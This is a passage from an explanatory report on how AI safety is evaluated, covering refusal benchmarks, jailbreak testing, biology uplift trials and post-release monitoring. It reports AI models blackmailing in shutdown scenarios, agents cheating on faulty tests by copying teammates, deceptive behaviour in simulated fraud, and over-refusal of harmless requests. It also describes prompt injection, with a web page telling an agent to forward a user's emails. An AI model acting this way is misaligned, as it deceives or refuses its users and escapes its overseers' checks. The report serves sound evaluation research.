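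A less direct method worked better. The team wrote conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These conversations produced the same improvement on the three scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better in an automated audit.

One likely explanation is that a model can learn to turn down blackmail in stories about shutdowns without learning much that applies elsewhere. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. So good behaviour on the training examples, or on a test that resembles them, doesn't show what a model will do in other situations. Propensity tests are more convincing when the developer has not trained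 the model on anything similar to the test, and a developer that publishes a score should disclose whether it has.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 percent on the blackmail scenarios and similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cover a limited set of situations and cannot rule out harmful behaviour in others.

### Counting unsafe answers

The simplest way to evaluate safeguards is to send a model harmful requests and count how often it gives a harmful answer. AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit consortium MLCommons, does this on a large scale. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Each test is one request and one response, and a group of specially trained language models judges whether the response violates the benchmark's rules. MLCommons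 keeps the details of these judges secret because a developer could otherwise use them as a filter and get a perfect score without making its product completely safe.

A system's score is the percentage of its responses that violate the rules, and most of the grades compare this score with that of a reference system. The reference is the worse of the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. If the reference had a violation rate of 2 percent, the grades would work out like this:

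| Grade | Rule | Violation rate if the reference scores 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% of responses | at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | at most half the reference rate | above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | between half and 1.5 times the reference rate | above 1%, below 3% |
| Fair | from 1.5 to just under 3 times | from 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more |

Only "Excellent" has a fixed meaning. As the best small models improve, a system that hasn't changed can drop from Good to Fair. A relative grade may help someone choose between products, but someone who wants to know how much harm to expect needs the percentage.

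The number of refusals can differ from the number of safe answers, because a model may condemn a crime and then explain how to commit it, or agree to help but provide nothing useful. The judges in the newer version of the benchmark therefore give each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale is a violation.

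### Over-refusal

A chatbot that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would earn a safety grade of Excellent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) calls a system that does nothing "vacuously safe" and recommends reading safety scores alongside capability scores. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it is the opposite error to answering a harmful one. For example, a nurse who asks about the lethal dose of a common painkiller usually has a good reason, and a model that refuses to answer may cause harm.

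To measure over-refusal, testers need a second set of requests that look dangerous but aren't. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report how often their safeguards block benign prompts and how easily people can get around the safeguards. GovAI says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

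Filters, which scan requests and answers separately from the model, can make the same two errors. Suppose a service receives ten million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 99 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It will miss 10 harmful requests and block about 100,000 harmless ones, so 99 percent of the requests it blocks will be harmless. The developer could make the filter less strict, but it would then miss more harmful requests, so one error rate can be low while the other is high.

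Caution also makes a model less useful when the danger is a wrong answer rather than a harmful one. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models were aware of their uncertainty, but noted that it limited their usefulness. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more of their answers. Which company's models scored better would therefore depend on whether the score counted only false statements or only answered questions.

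### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model responds safely to all 1,000 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^1000. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the tester sets this chance at 5 percent and solves for p:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

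The 95 percent upper bound is therefore about 0.3 percent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would produce no failures. A rate of 0.3 percent would still mean 30,000 failures in ten million similar requests. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests would take about three million trials without a failure. The bound also depends on how many violations the judge misses. If the judge misses one in six, the bound after 1,000 apparently clean trials rises from 0.30 to about 0.36 percent. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand requests made up of 100 questions, each in ten slightly different wordings, may provide little more evidence than the 100 questions would.

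Results for individual hazards often come from much smaller samples. The jailbreak benchmark that Maple and colleagues describe uses 24 basic requests for each hazard. A model that handles all 24 safely could still have a failure rate of almost 12 percent.

One genuine success in a capability test shows that the model has the capability. But the claim that a model will never help anyone write malware covers every possible request, so one failure refutes it and no finite number of refusals can prove it. Developers can make a more modest claim, for example that the model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. A single failure does not refute that claim, and a large enough random sample of those requests can support it.

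Attackers undermine even the modest claim, because they don't choose their requests at random. If only one wording in ten million gets past a model's refusals, a test of 1,000 random wordings will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds it can reuse it and post it online for others. The failure rate for people using that wording would then be close to 100 percent, even though the model hasn't changed.

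Searching for such wordings can be quick. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval used software that adjusted its prompts based on the target's responses. The prompts' success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. Ghosh and colleagues therefore warn that an expert who adapts to a particular model would get a much higher rate of unsafe responses than AILuminate measures.

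### Adding known attacks

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark partly tests for this. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Maple and colleagues sent the same 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent, an average "resilience gap" of 7.57 percentage points.

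The gap varied widely between models. The three smallest models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have recognised the attacks and refused, which would be a strength. But they may also have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right. If a model gave safe responses only because it misunderstood the requests, a more capable successor could be less safe.

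Responses to plain requests were a particularly poor guide to responses under attack for the hazards that models refused most reliably. Under attack, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.56 to 16.67 percent for violent crime and from 3.65 to 17.85 percent for indiscriminate weapons. The starting rates are uncertain because the samples were small. With 24 requests and eight models, 1.56 percent is three unsafe responses out of 192. The increase is still large, and it makes sense because the models had learned to refuse these requests when they could recognise them, and the attacks made them harder to recognise.

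The automated judge is a weakness of the study. On a set of responses that people had also labelled, it misclassified 16.4 percent of the hazardous responses as safe and 37.9 percent of the safe ones as hazardous. At that error rate across the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would appear unsafe 37.9 percent of the time. That is twice the overall rate of unsafe responses that Maple and colleagues found under attack, so the judge must raise fewer false alarms on the benchmark's own responses, perhaps because many of them are simple refusals, but it is unclear how many fewer. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as precise and have more confidence in the comparisons between models.

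### How much work it takes to break through

The jailbreak benchmark uses a fixed set of published techniques and allows one message per conversation, while real attackers can keep trying and learn from their failures. If nearly every model will eventually fail, a more useful measure is how much time and skill an attacker needs to make it fail.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", which works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. But for requests related to biological misuse, one model took 40 times as much expert time to break as another released six months earlier.

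That is real progress, but how reassuring it is depends on the starting point, since a fortyfold increase turns ten minutes into less than seven hours but a week into most of a year. The result also applies to only one category of request, and the institute found that safeguards vary between models. A published jailbreak may take the next person only a few minutes to use, unless the developer has fixed the problem.

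The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process for developers. They should state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and plans are sufficient. The safeguards may block harmful behaviour, keep dangerous people from gaining access, or keep the other protections working over time. The institute recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or at least review it.

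Stating the requirement first matters because the same result can be good or bad depending on the attacker. A safeguard that takes a skilled tester three days to defeat might stop a casual attacker but not a well-funded criminal group. Developers also need to test the safeguards together. If a model's refusals fail once in 100 attempts and a filter misses one harmful message in 20, the combination would fail once in 2,000 if the failures were independent. But the failures may well be correlated, since wording that disguises the purpose of a request may get it past both the model and the filter.

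*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of risk. Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represent what a misuser would need. Red-team members then try to get useful answers from the model, and the developer plots how many requests each member has fulfilled against the hours spent. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards), so a vague or garbled answer counts for little even if the model didn't refuse.

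Account bans need separate treatment because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the example, the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. A different team estimates how long the penalty should be by finding out what it takes to open a new account.

The developer can then compare the effort of breaking the safeguards with the benefit of the model's help. If that help would save a novice 50 hours but getting past the safeguards would take 200, the model would be of little use to that person. If a jailbreak posted online cut the 200 hours to two, the model would be very useful. Where the answer is less obvious, Clymer and colleagues suggest estimating how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend and how their chances of success rise with that time.

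Clymer and colleagues' estimate is an attempt to fill a gap that Google DeepMind had acknowledged a month earlier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk. The estimate depends on expert guesses about attackers, so it is probably more useful for showing which assumptions matter than as a reliable number.

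Several of those assumptions could fail. The requests must represent what misusers will ask for, the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the released product, and the red team must be more skilled than the attackers it stands in for. The model must also behave in the test as it would in use, and it may not if it can recognise tests. Real attackers might put in more effort than a red team, so Google DeepMind gives its red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them.

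Even a sound estimate goes out of date as people discover new attacks. The developer in the example therefore keeps its red team working after release and watches for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. It assumes it would need a month to fix a serious weakness or restrict access, so the estimated risk over the coming month has to stay acceptable even if the safeguards suddenly stop working.

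## Whether safe use can be judged from tests of the model alone

Many of the requests that are useful to a criminal look harmless, so a well-behaved model will answer them without a jailbreak. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue from such cases that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe by looking at the model alone.

### The argument from missing context

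Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model often can't know this, and a misuser can withhold anything that would give the plan away.
3. Without that information, the model has to treat a harmful request and an identical harmless one alike. It will either help some criminals or turn away many honest users.
4. Tests of how the model responds therefore can't establish that its use is safe.

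Phishing is the best example of misuse that can't be identified from the model's output alone. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, but so may an ordinary office email. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. The only way to be sure that a model won't write phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails.

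The same is true of disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask a perfectly accurate model to summarise real news stories, then add the misleading framing themselves. On pathogens, they say the information is already online and most of an attacker's questions would be about general biology. The hard parts are getting materials, keeping cells alive in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen.

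They still see a use for testing. They think a red team should find out what attackers can newly do with a model, to give early warning to the people who run defences such as email scanners. This is effectively a capability evaluation. They don't think the red team should ask whether the model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. They also limit their argument to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and models that cheat at their tasks.

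### Where the argument is weaker

Some outputs are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and Narayanan and Kapoor give sexual images of children as an example. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as another, but withdrew that example because a model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented. They still think refusing all nudity is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

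The third step therefore depends partly on how many people with good reasons to ask would be refused. Refusing everyone is acceptable when there are few such people, and a developer can give them access separately. Requests for instructions for making a nerve agent are like the nude images in this respect, while questions about keeping cells alive are like the emails. A refusal test is therefore good evidence of whether a model handles nerve agent requests safely, but it provides very little evidence for questions about cells.

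The second step understates how much of the context a developer controls. A single message may reveal almost nothing about the user, but the service may hold hundreds of that user's earlier requests. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that finding misuse in an account's history is far easier than building safety into the model. An agent also receives more context than a chatbot does. If a user asks it to write the email, build a fake login page and collect the passwords, the purpose is plain. The user could split the work between several accounts or models, but that takes time, and testers can measure how much. These are good reasons to test the whole service, not only the model.

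Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's controls on its use and lets users strip out its refusals, so a good refusal rate in testing won't hold in most settings after release. The developer's main remaining influence is over what the model is able to do, which makes a capability test the best safety evidence it can get before release. If skilled testers can't get useful help with a weapon from the model, even after fine-tuning it, that result should hold in most settings where someone might use it.

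Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about open models. They helped write a framework that compares the risk from these models with the risk from tools people already have. Using it, they and their coauthors found little added risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but substantial added risk from fake intimate images. The finding on vulnerabilities dates from 2024 or earlier and is a poor guide now, because models have become much better at hacking since then.

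In a direct reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This point is about where to put safeguards, and it is compatible with the fourth step of the argument. Training a model to refuse may be well worth doing even though a count of its refusals can't show that its use is safe.

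The argument shows that good behaviour in a test doesn't establish safe use. It is a much weaker objection to inferring low risk from weak capability, because that inference doesn't depend on the model recognising a bad purpose.

### Three layers of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) borrows from safety engineering a way to test the setting in which a model is used. Engineers used to assess each component of a plant for possible failures and treat the combined results as an assessment of the whole plant. That approach suited tightly controlled processes, but it works badly where people and software interact freely.

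Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers the AI system and its parts. The human interaction layer covers what happens to the people who use the system, including whether it works equally well for all of them. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment. They use "capability" broadly to include the model's factual errors and stereotypes, its training data and its filters, so most tests of propensities and safeguards would also fall under the capability layer.

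"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" uses misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, testers can check a chatbot's statements against reference works. Suppose they find that 4 percent of its answers to health questions are false. They would still need tests at the human interaction layer to learn how many people believe those answers. If users check and reject three quarters of the false answers, 1 percent of the health answers mislead someone.

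Suppose the developer then halves the error rate to 2 percent. Users notice that the chatbot is usually right and become less careful, so they catch only 40 percent of the false answers. Then 1.2 percent of answers mislead someone, slightly more than before, although the model has improved. These numbers are invented, but Weidinger and colleagues want controlled experiments to test for effects such as excessive trust. They also cite evidence that people believe false information more readily in a video than in text, so a system that produces video may mislead more people than one that produces text with the same error rate.

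Whether false beliefs spread further depends on newsrooms, fact-checkers and what people expect from shared information. In May 2023, several news outlets relied on an AI-generated image to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. A test of the image generator could have shown that it made convincing pictures of explosions, but not that journalists would publish one without checking it.

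Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and very few were at the other two. One reason is that experiments with people take far more time and money than running a benchmark.

### Biology benchmarks and novices in a laboratory

Uplift studies, which measure how much better people do with a model's help, belong to the human interaction layer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial was the largest public one of its kind when it appeared in February 2026.

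The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

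The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2 percent) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). In the table below, a ratio above 1 means that the group with models succeeded more often.

| Task | Success rate with models ÷ rate without | 95% confidence interval |
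|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (three tasks) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. But the interval for the core sequence is very wide, and two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against the 22-point improvement the researchers had planned for, since the upper end of the interval for the difference is about 7 points. But it does little to rule out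 a doubling of a small chance, which might matter for a rare catastrophe.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and those who succeeded with models did so about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7 against 62.5 percent) and statistically significant, although the researchers made several such comparisons without adjusting for their number. They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. In a pooled analysis added after the trial, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

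The clearest sign that models helped was in cell culture, although Narayanan and Kapoor had named keeping cells alive as one of the hard parts that information alone wouldn't solve. More than half of the participants without models managed it anyway.

Benchmark results from the same period were much more alarming. Hong and colleagues cite results in which leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. They chose the models for the trial partly because of high scores on a virology test and on questions about cloning. Yet cloning was the one individual task on which the group with models did slightly worse than the group without them. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. The group with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar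 rates.

An expert might have caught those mistakes. Benchmark questions also come from experts and use technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. Some of the skill is manual and visual, which may be why both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The participants may also have used the models badly, since about 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

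The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because its participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and otherwise used older models. Later models may make fewer errors in choosing sequences and materials, which would help most with cloning. They may help less with steps that depend on manual skill, unless they can guide a novice using a camera or run laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested only novices, so its results don't measure how much a trained biologist would gain.

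The study's results came out six months after the last session, and developers had released newer models by then. A benchmark takes hours to repeat on a new model, but an eight-week trial can't keep up with the release schedule. Developers will therefore keep relying on benchmarks to estimate uplift, with occasional trials to check how far off the estimates are.

### How teammates change a model's behaviour

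The setting can also change what a model tends to do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, with the designs and predictions fixed in advance, on 20,111 AI agents, each a single working session of a model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent that passed the faulty test by tailoring its code to it had cheated.

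OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments, cheated in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Once the record contained a cheat that the automatic checker had accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, although the model's weights and the rule against cheating had not changed.

The jump from 7 to 94 percent exaggerates the effect of the teammate, because the team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. That statement was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. A later experiment gives a better comparison and still shows a very large effect. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, and 44 percent of agents cheated when there were none, compared with 96 percent when there was one.

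An agent that sees a teammate's cheat might take it as permission, or might simply learn from it how to pass the test. In the second case, part of the increase in cheating reflects ability, not willingness. To separate the two effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed the label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent, so approval matters. But 68 percent is far above the rate for lone agents, which suggests that seeing the method also matters. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and about a third of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record still cheated.

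Not every model was susceptible. When the models could see one accepted cheat, cheating by the older GPT-4.1 rose from 9 to 86 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Claude models in general may not resist this influence, however. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The experiments were narrow, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The effect also faded in some conditions. A fresh agent that took over with only its predecessor's notes cheated at close to the normal rate. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but on the second all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

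Even so, a developer that had tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have reported a cheating rate of 7 percent and badly misjudged how it would behave in a team. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that even a smaller change, such as a different test format, can shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. It recommends testing models in all the set-ups that developers and their customers intend to use. The Code's category of affordances covers some aspects of these set-ups, and Vaid's results suggest that it should also include the graded work of other agents.

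### Monitoring after release

Nobody can test every combination of users, tools and teammates before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap between how models perform in pre-release tests and how they behave in real-world use. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses in more than 300,000 real interactions.

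Monitoring a model in use covers more conversations than testing can, and those conversations involve real users. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of including an example. A service with a million conversations a day would produce about ten examples daily, though somebody would still have to recognise them. Monitoring can also detect uses that no tester thought of and attacks that didn't exist when the model was released.

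*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information that monitoring draws on: how companies have built the model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and harms follow. A provider that sells its model to other companies may see little of what happens inside their products, so it depends on those companies' reports.

Many of those companies may have little to report. According to figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), fewer than half of organisations monitor their AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9 percent of small firms do. These figures cover AI users in general, and the largest developers probably monitor more. But in 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers published too little for anyone to judge how well their monitoring for misuse worked.

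Logs are also weak evidence of cause. If a chatbot's users hold more false beliefs about vaccines than other people do, the chatbot may have misled them, or people with such beliefs may be more likely to use it. Weidinger and colleagues recommend adding controlled experiments, or releasing a system to a few organisations first and comparing them with others that don't have it. If someone is making a biological weapon, the logs might contain only ordinary questions about biology, because the rest of the work happens in a laboratory that the model's developer can't see.

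Evidence of actual harm comes too late to prevent that harm. A developer can accept this for frequent, minor problems that it can fix in the next update. But it needs evidence about the risk of a biological attack before release, from capability tests, uplift studies and attempts to break the safeguards. If it has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model even if monitoring finds a problem.

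## Tests that belong to both kinds or are filed under the wrong one

Some tests measure ability and behaviour at once, and others measure one while their label suggests the other. One way to check what a test measures is to ask what would change its score. A pure capability score changes only with the model's knowledge and skills, and a pure propensity score changes only with its habits. Many real scores would change with either.

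### Refusals and inability

A capability test that counts refusals as wrong answers shows what an ordinary user gets from the model and understates what the model can do.

Government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, assessed capability and safety separately. According to TechInformed, the testers compared K3's capabilities with those of closed US models whose system-level safeguards they had disabled, so that blocked requests would not lower the US models' scores. Their separate safety finding was that K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Neither result shows how K3 compares with the US models that the public can use, because those have their safeguards switched on.

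K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, according to NIST, the US standards agency. ExploitBench tracks milestones toward a working attack, so a model can score well above zero without completing one. On 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never reached the last milestone, which was running code of its choice on the target. The strongest comparison models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

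### Quizzes about dangerous subjects

A quiz on virology or nerve agents is a capability test for a specific risk, though people often call it a safety benchmark because the subject is dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes work on models' biological knowledge in a survey of safety benchmarks. A model's score on such a quiz rises when it learns more about the subject, and as long as it answers the questions, its willingness to help a terrorist makes no difference.

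The label also makes it unclear whether a high score is good. On most safety benchmarks it is, but here it means that the model answers more questions about weapons correctly. A developer could turn the result into a safety score by counting wrong answers instead. This would make some sense, since a model without this knowledge can't help much with a weapon. However, the score would get worse with almost every new generation of models, even if their safeguards improved a great deal.

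Other tests on Vanschoren's list combine capability and safety evaluation. OpenDeception puts models in simulated situations such as telephone fraud and measures both how often they intend to deceive and how often they succeed. Keeping those rates separate is helpful. A model that tries to deceive in 80 percent of conversations and succeeds in half of those attempts deceives people as often as one that tries in 40 percent and always succeeds. The developer of the first model mainly needs to change its behaviour, while the developer of the second should also worry about how persuasive it is.

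In OpenAI's MakeMePay, which Vanschoren also lists, one model tries to talk another into handing over money. The game gives the first model that goal, so the result is evidence of its persuasive skill but little evidence of whether it would try to con anyone on its own initiative.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a safeguard that lowers capability

Most safeguards leave a model's abilities in place, but removing dangerous material from its training data is meant to weaken those abilities. Moonshot AI tried this with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback.

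*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of its hacking tests. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at attacking software as post-training increased. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both before releasing the weights and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then measured the effect on an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the model's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

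| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The 81 percent figure measures capability. The 9.5-point gap between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is the result of a safeguard evaluation, although Moonshot got it by running a capability test twice. Counting refusals would have missed this safeguard's effect, because it doesn't work by making the model refuse.

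Maier welcomes the comparison because such comparisons are rare, but points out that the cut was modest. It could also easily be chance if the test was small. The smallest test that could produce all four percentages has 21 tasks, of which the two versions of K3.1 Pro would have solved 19 and 17. Tests of 42 or 63 tasks would give the same percentages, but unless the test had many more than 21 tasks, Moonshot's figures are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

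The gap between the two versions also depends on the number of attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, going from three attempts to six would raise the success rate to about 96 percent for the released model and about 99 percent for the uncut version. The safeguard would then mostly make an attacker use a little more computing time. If the released model failed because it could never solve certain tasks, extra attempts wouldn't help and the gap would remain.

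Someone who downloads the model could also try to reverse the cut by training it on hacking material. This is probably harder than removing refusals, because the attacker would have to find or build suitable exercises. A proper test of the safeguard would measure how much training it takes to return the score to 90.5 percent.

Moonshot justified the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. According to Maier, the company said it did not want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently in December 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest.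 In July, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and it thinks the gap has broadly held.

So Moonshot seems to be right that its model did not go beyond what AI could already do in hacking. But Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, notes that Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. Moonshot can't do that with a model that people run on their own computers. AISI's testers also didn't need a jailbreak, because K3.1 Pro refused none of their tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42. The two models are about equally capable on these networks, but a criminal could use K3.1 Pro much more easily.

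### Malicious instructions in web pages

An attacker can plant instructions in a web page for an AI agent to read, such as an instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Vanschoren's survey puts tests of resistance to prompt injection under cybersecurity, together with tests of offensive hacking skill. The hacking tests measure a capability that could be used against other people, whereas the prompt injection tests measure how well the model resists attempts to make it act against its own user.

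Resistance to planted instructions is a safety property, but it is usually scored by the share of attacks that succeed, which also depends on capability. A less capable agent may try to follow a planted instruction to forward emails but fail to work out how. To separate resistance from capability, testers can have the user openly ask for the same action and measure how often the agent succeeds.

Suppose model A carries out the attacker's instruction on 20 of 100 pages and model B on 30. When the user asks for the same action, A succeeds on 25 pages and B on 95. If each model obeyed the attacker only on pages where it could also perform the action for the user, A obeyed on 80 percent of the pages it could handle and B on about 32 percent. A would then look safer on the raw count only because it is less capable, and a successor with B's skill that obeyed at the same rate as A would carry out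 about 76 of the 100 attacks.

More capability can also help a model resist attacks, because the model has to distinguish what its user wants from what a web page tells it to do. An upgrade could therefore raise or lower the attack success rate. That rate is still the right number for someone deciding whether to let an agent read their email today, but it is a poor guide to the next model unless the testers also report whether attacks failed because the agent ignored them or because it couldn't carry them out.

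### Task length and loss of control

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI agent can complete on its own with 50 percent reliability. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it, so a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. Vanschoren reported in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it slightly more than tripled each year.

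This is a capability measure, because it would rise if the model became better at long programming jobs but would not change if the model became more inclined to resist shutdown. Vanschoren nevertheless lists it among the safety benchmarks for loss of control.

A model that loses track of its work after ten minutes is unlikely to escape anyone's control for long, so a short time horizon is reassuring. A long horizon only removes that reassurance, because an obedient model and one that secretly pursued its own aims could have the same horizon.

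Classifying the time horizon as a safety benchmark conflicts with Vanschoren's own argument. The study recommends supplementing general capability scores with safety benchmarks because these can identify models with harmful tendencies, whatever their general intelligence. The time horizon can't do that. It measures roughly the same thing as a general capability score, so a regulator who used both could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

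### The Safetywashing study

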